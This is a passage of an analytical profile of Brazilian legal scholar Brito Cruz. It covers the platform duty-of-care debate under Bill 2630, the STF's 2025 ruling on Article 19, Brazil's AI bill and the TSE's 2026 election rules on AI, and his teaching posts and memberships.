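A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The idea entered Brazil's debate on platforms in 2023 through Bill 2630, which the Senate had passed in 2020. The federal government later proposed adding the duty to the bill, drawing on European and British law. The May 2023 version would have required platforms to act against illegal content such as incitement to coups, terrorism, encouragement of suicide, crimes against children, and discrimination. The authorities would have judged a platform on its overall effort,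 using its risk assessments, transparency reports and handling of complaints, and would not have penalized it for a single missed post.

The bill did not settle who would do the judging. It came close to a vote in April 2023, but opposition parties resisted and the Chamber of Deputies never voted on it.

Brito Cruz and colleagues drew four conclusions from the workshop:

- Brazil needs to update the Marco Civil or pass a new law with duties to be transparent and to detect and reduce risks. Electoral law needs updating too.
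- Lawyers should develop the duty of care mainly as an administrative obligation, separate from liability for damages.
- Whoever supervises platforms must have technical expertise and be independent of both the government and business.
- Civil society should help design and apply the rules, and any cooperation with platforms should include ways to measure their performance.

The second conclusion depends on the difference between lawsuits and administrative regulation. If a false post ruins someone's reputation, that person can sue for damages, and a judge decides who pays. An administrative regulator would instead ask whether the platform had studied how its recommendation system spreads such posts, and could penalise it for not doing so even if nobody had sued.

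Some participants objected that the duty was too vague. The concept is new to Brazilian law, and they were not sure that *dever de cuidado*, the literal translation of "duty of care", was the right term. Judges might interpret it differently, and companies would not know what to do. Other participants proposed duties that vary with a platform's type, size and risks, so that a small forum would not have to meet the same requirements as Instagram. That would make the duty fairer, but it would still be unclear until someone wrote down the specific steps it required.

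A related worry was that platforms would delete lawful posts to stay out of trouble. Leonardi had raised the same objection to "notice and takedown" in 2010. The brief's best answer is to judge a company's systems as a whole, which removes the threat of a penalty for each mistake. But the problem could return if a regulator treats a high number of removals as a sign of effort. Participants also noted that politicians use the language of free expression to block any regulation, which may be true but does not answer the objection.

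One participant argued that a new regulator would create bureaucracy and duplicate the work of courts and existing agencies. The three authors replied in their own voice that this argument seemed to confuse civil with administrative liability. Their reply works for the courts, which mainly settle disputes that others bring to them, but is weaker for existing agencies, some of which already have administrative powers. The brief lists options for strengthening the data protection authority and Cade, the competition authority, and notes that Anatel has no experience with content moderation.

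### The STF ruling and pending laws

The workshop took place just as the STF was beginning to hear the two cases on Article 19. Several participants favoured a compromise that kept a general liability rule, with exceptions or extra duties for different kinds of platform. The court took a similar approach on 26 June 2025, holding by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional.

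Until Congress passes a new law, a platform can be liable if it ignores a complaint about a post that is criminal or otherwise unlawful. Liability still requires a court order for defamation and similar offences, and for email and private messaging. The court presumes that a platform is liable for unlawful paid advertisements and for unlawful content spread by networks of automated accounts. For the most serious material, including attacks on democracy, terrorism and sexual crimes against children, a platform is liable if its systems fail to prevent or remove it, though a single post is not enough to prove such a failure.

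This last rule closely resembles the duty of care in Bill 2630, including its emphasis on overall effort. But the STF placed it within civil liability and left judges to apply it, whereas the workshop had concluded that the duty should be mainly administrative. The similarity is poor evidence that the brief influenced the justices, because the brief and the justices both drew on a debate under way since 2023.

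The federal government issued its own decrees in 2026, but Congress has still not passed a general law on platforms. On 30 November, Maranhão and Cintra de Melo (2026) argued in *Qual regulação para as redes digitais?* that the decisions of the STF and the TSE treat the symptom and that Brazil still lacks a law to make platforms transparent. The workshop had asked for much the same thing two years earlier.

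Competition law may change sooner. The workshop had discussed a wider role for Cade. In mid-November, Gullino (2026) reported in *O apoio de especialistas estrangeiros ao PL dos Mercados Digitais* that the Chamber might vote on a bill to extend Cade's powers over technology companies.

### Statements on AI

Brito Cruz has signed little on AI, and apparently nothing on Bill 2338 or on the use of AI in the 2026 elections.

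Brito Cruz and colleagues' remark that deepfakes were rare in 2024 was part of the workshop's collective assessment. They supported it with two outside reports, one on how regional electoral courts had ruled in deepfake cases. They were right to treat the TSE's ban as only a possible reason for the rarity, because no comparable Brazilian election had been held without a ban, and campaigns may have found cheaper methods that worked well enough.

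In the April 2025 essay, he and Carvalho discussed AI as a moderation tool. By Meta's figures, automated systems found about 95 percent of the roughly 3 million posts it removed each month as hate speech. Meta also estimated that 10 to 20 percent of automated removals might be mistakes, which was part of its case for cutting back on them. Cruz and Carvalho observed that Zuckerberg had spent years promoting AI as the way to find harmful posts. They worried more about what would now go undetected than about the mistakes. Both concerns are reasonable, but the two figures alone cannot show which matters more because they exclude the harmful posts that the filters missed.

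Bill 2338, Brazil's main bill on AI, was moving through Congress during the same period. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 after receiving almost 200 amendments. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill would classify AI systems by their risk to human life and fundamental rights and set different rules for each level. The bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies when CGI.br, the committee that helps coordinate internet governance in Brazil, published a technical note on it, apparently in March 2026.

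The TSE acted faster, and on 2 March 2026 it approved rules on AI for that October's general elections (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). The rules include a ban on posting modified content on social media from 72 hours before the election until 24 hours after the vote.

### Teaching, memberships and books

Brito Cruz's posts outside InternetLab combine teaching with seats on professional and international bodies.

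| Post | Dates on record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral law commission, São Paulo bar | 2019 to 2020 | Global Network Initiative |
| Steering committee, World Movement for Democracy | member by October 2024 | Jost and Brito Cruz |
| Professor of law, IDP | in post by April 2025 | Cruz and Carvalho |
| Member, Global Network Initiative | joined 2025 | Global Network Initiative |
| Postgraduate teaching in digital law, FGV São Paulo | listed in 2025 or later | Global Network Initiative |

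IDP, the Instituto Brasileiro de Ensino, Desenvolvimento e Pesquisa, is a private school of law and public policy co-founded by Gilmar Mendes, a justice of the STF, the court Brito Cruz writes about. Brito Cruz still repeated his criticisms of Moraes in the essay he signed as an IDP professor.

Besides his own book and the one on electoral law, he co-wrote *A Internet no banco dos réus* ("The internet in the dock", 2017) and *Sobrevivendo nas Redes* ("Surviving on social networks", 2018), a guide for citizens. The World Movement for Democracy credits him with "numerous books" on online disinformation and propaganda, but the Global Network Initiative lists only four books, three of them co-written.

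These positions are good evidence that other specialists regard him as an expert. The bar commission is the strongest evidence in election law, the field of his doctorate, because it put him among practising lawyers. His international recognition comes from a narrower circle than it may seem, because the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, both launched the World Movement and shares the copyright in the Portuguese edition of the *Journal of Democracy*, where the essay with Carvalho appeared. The British Academy's support for the duty-of-care project is a more independent sign of interest from abroad, though he shares the credit with Kira and Hartmann.
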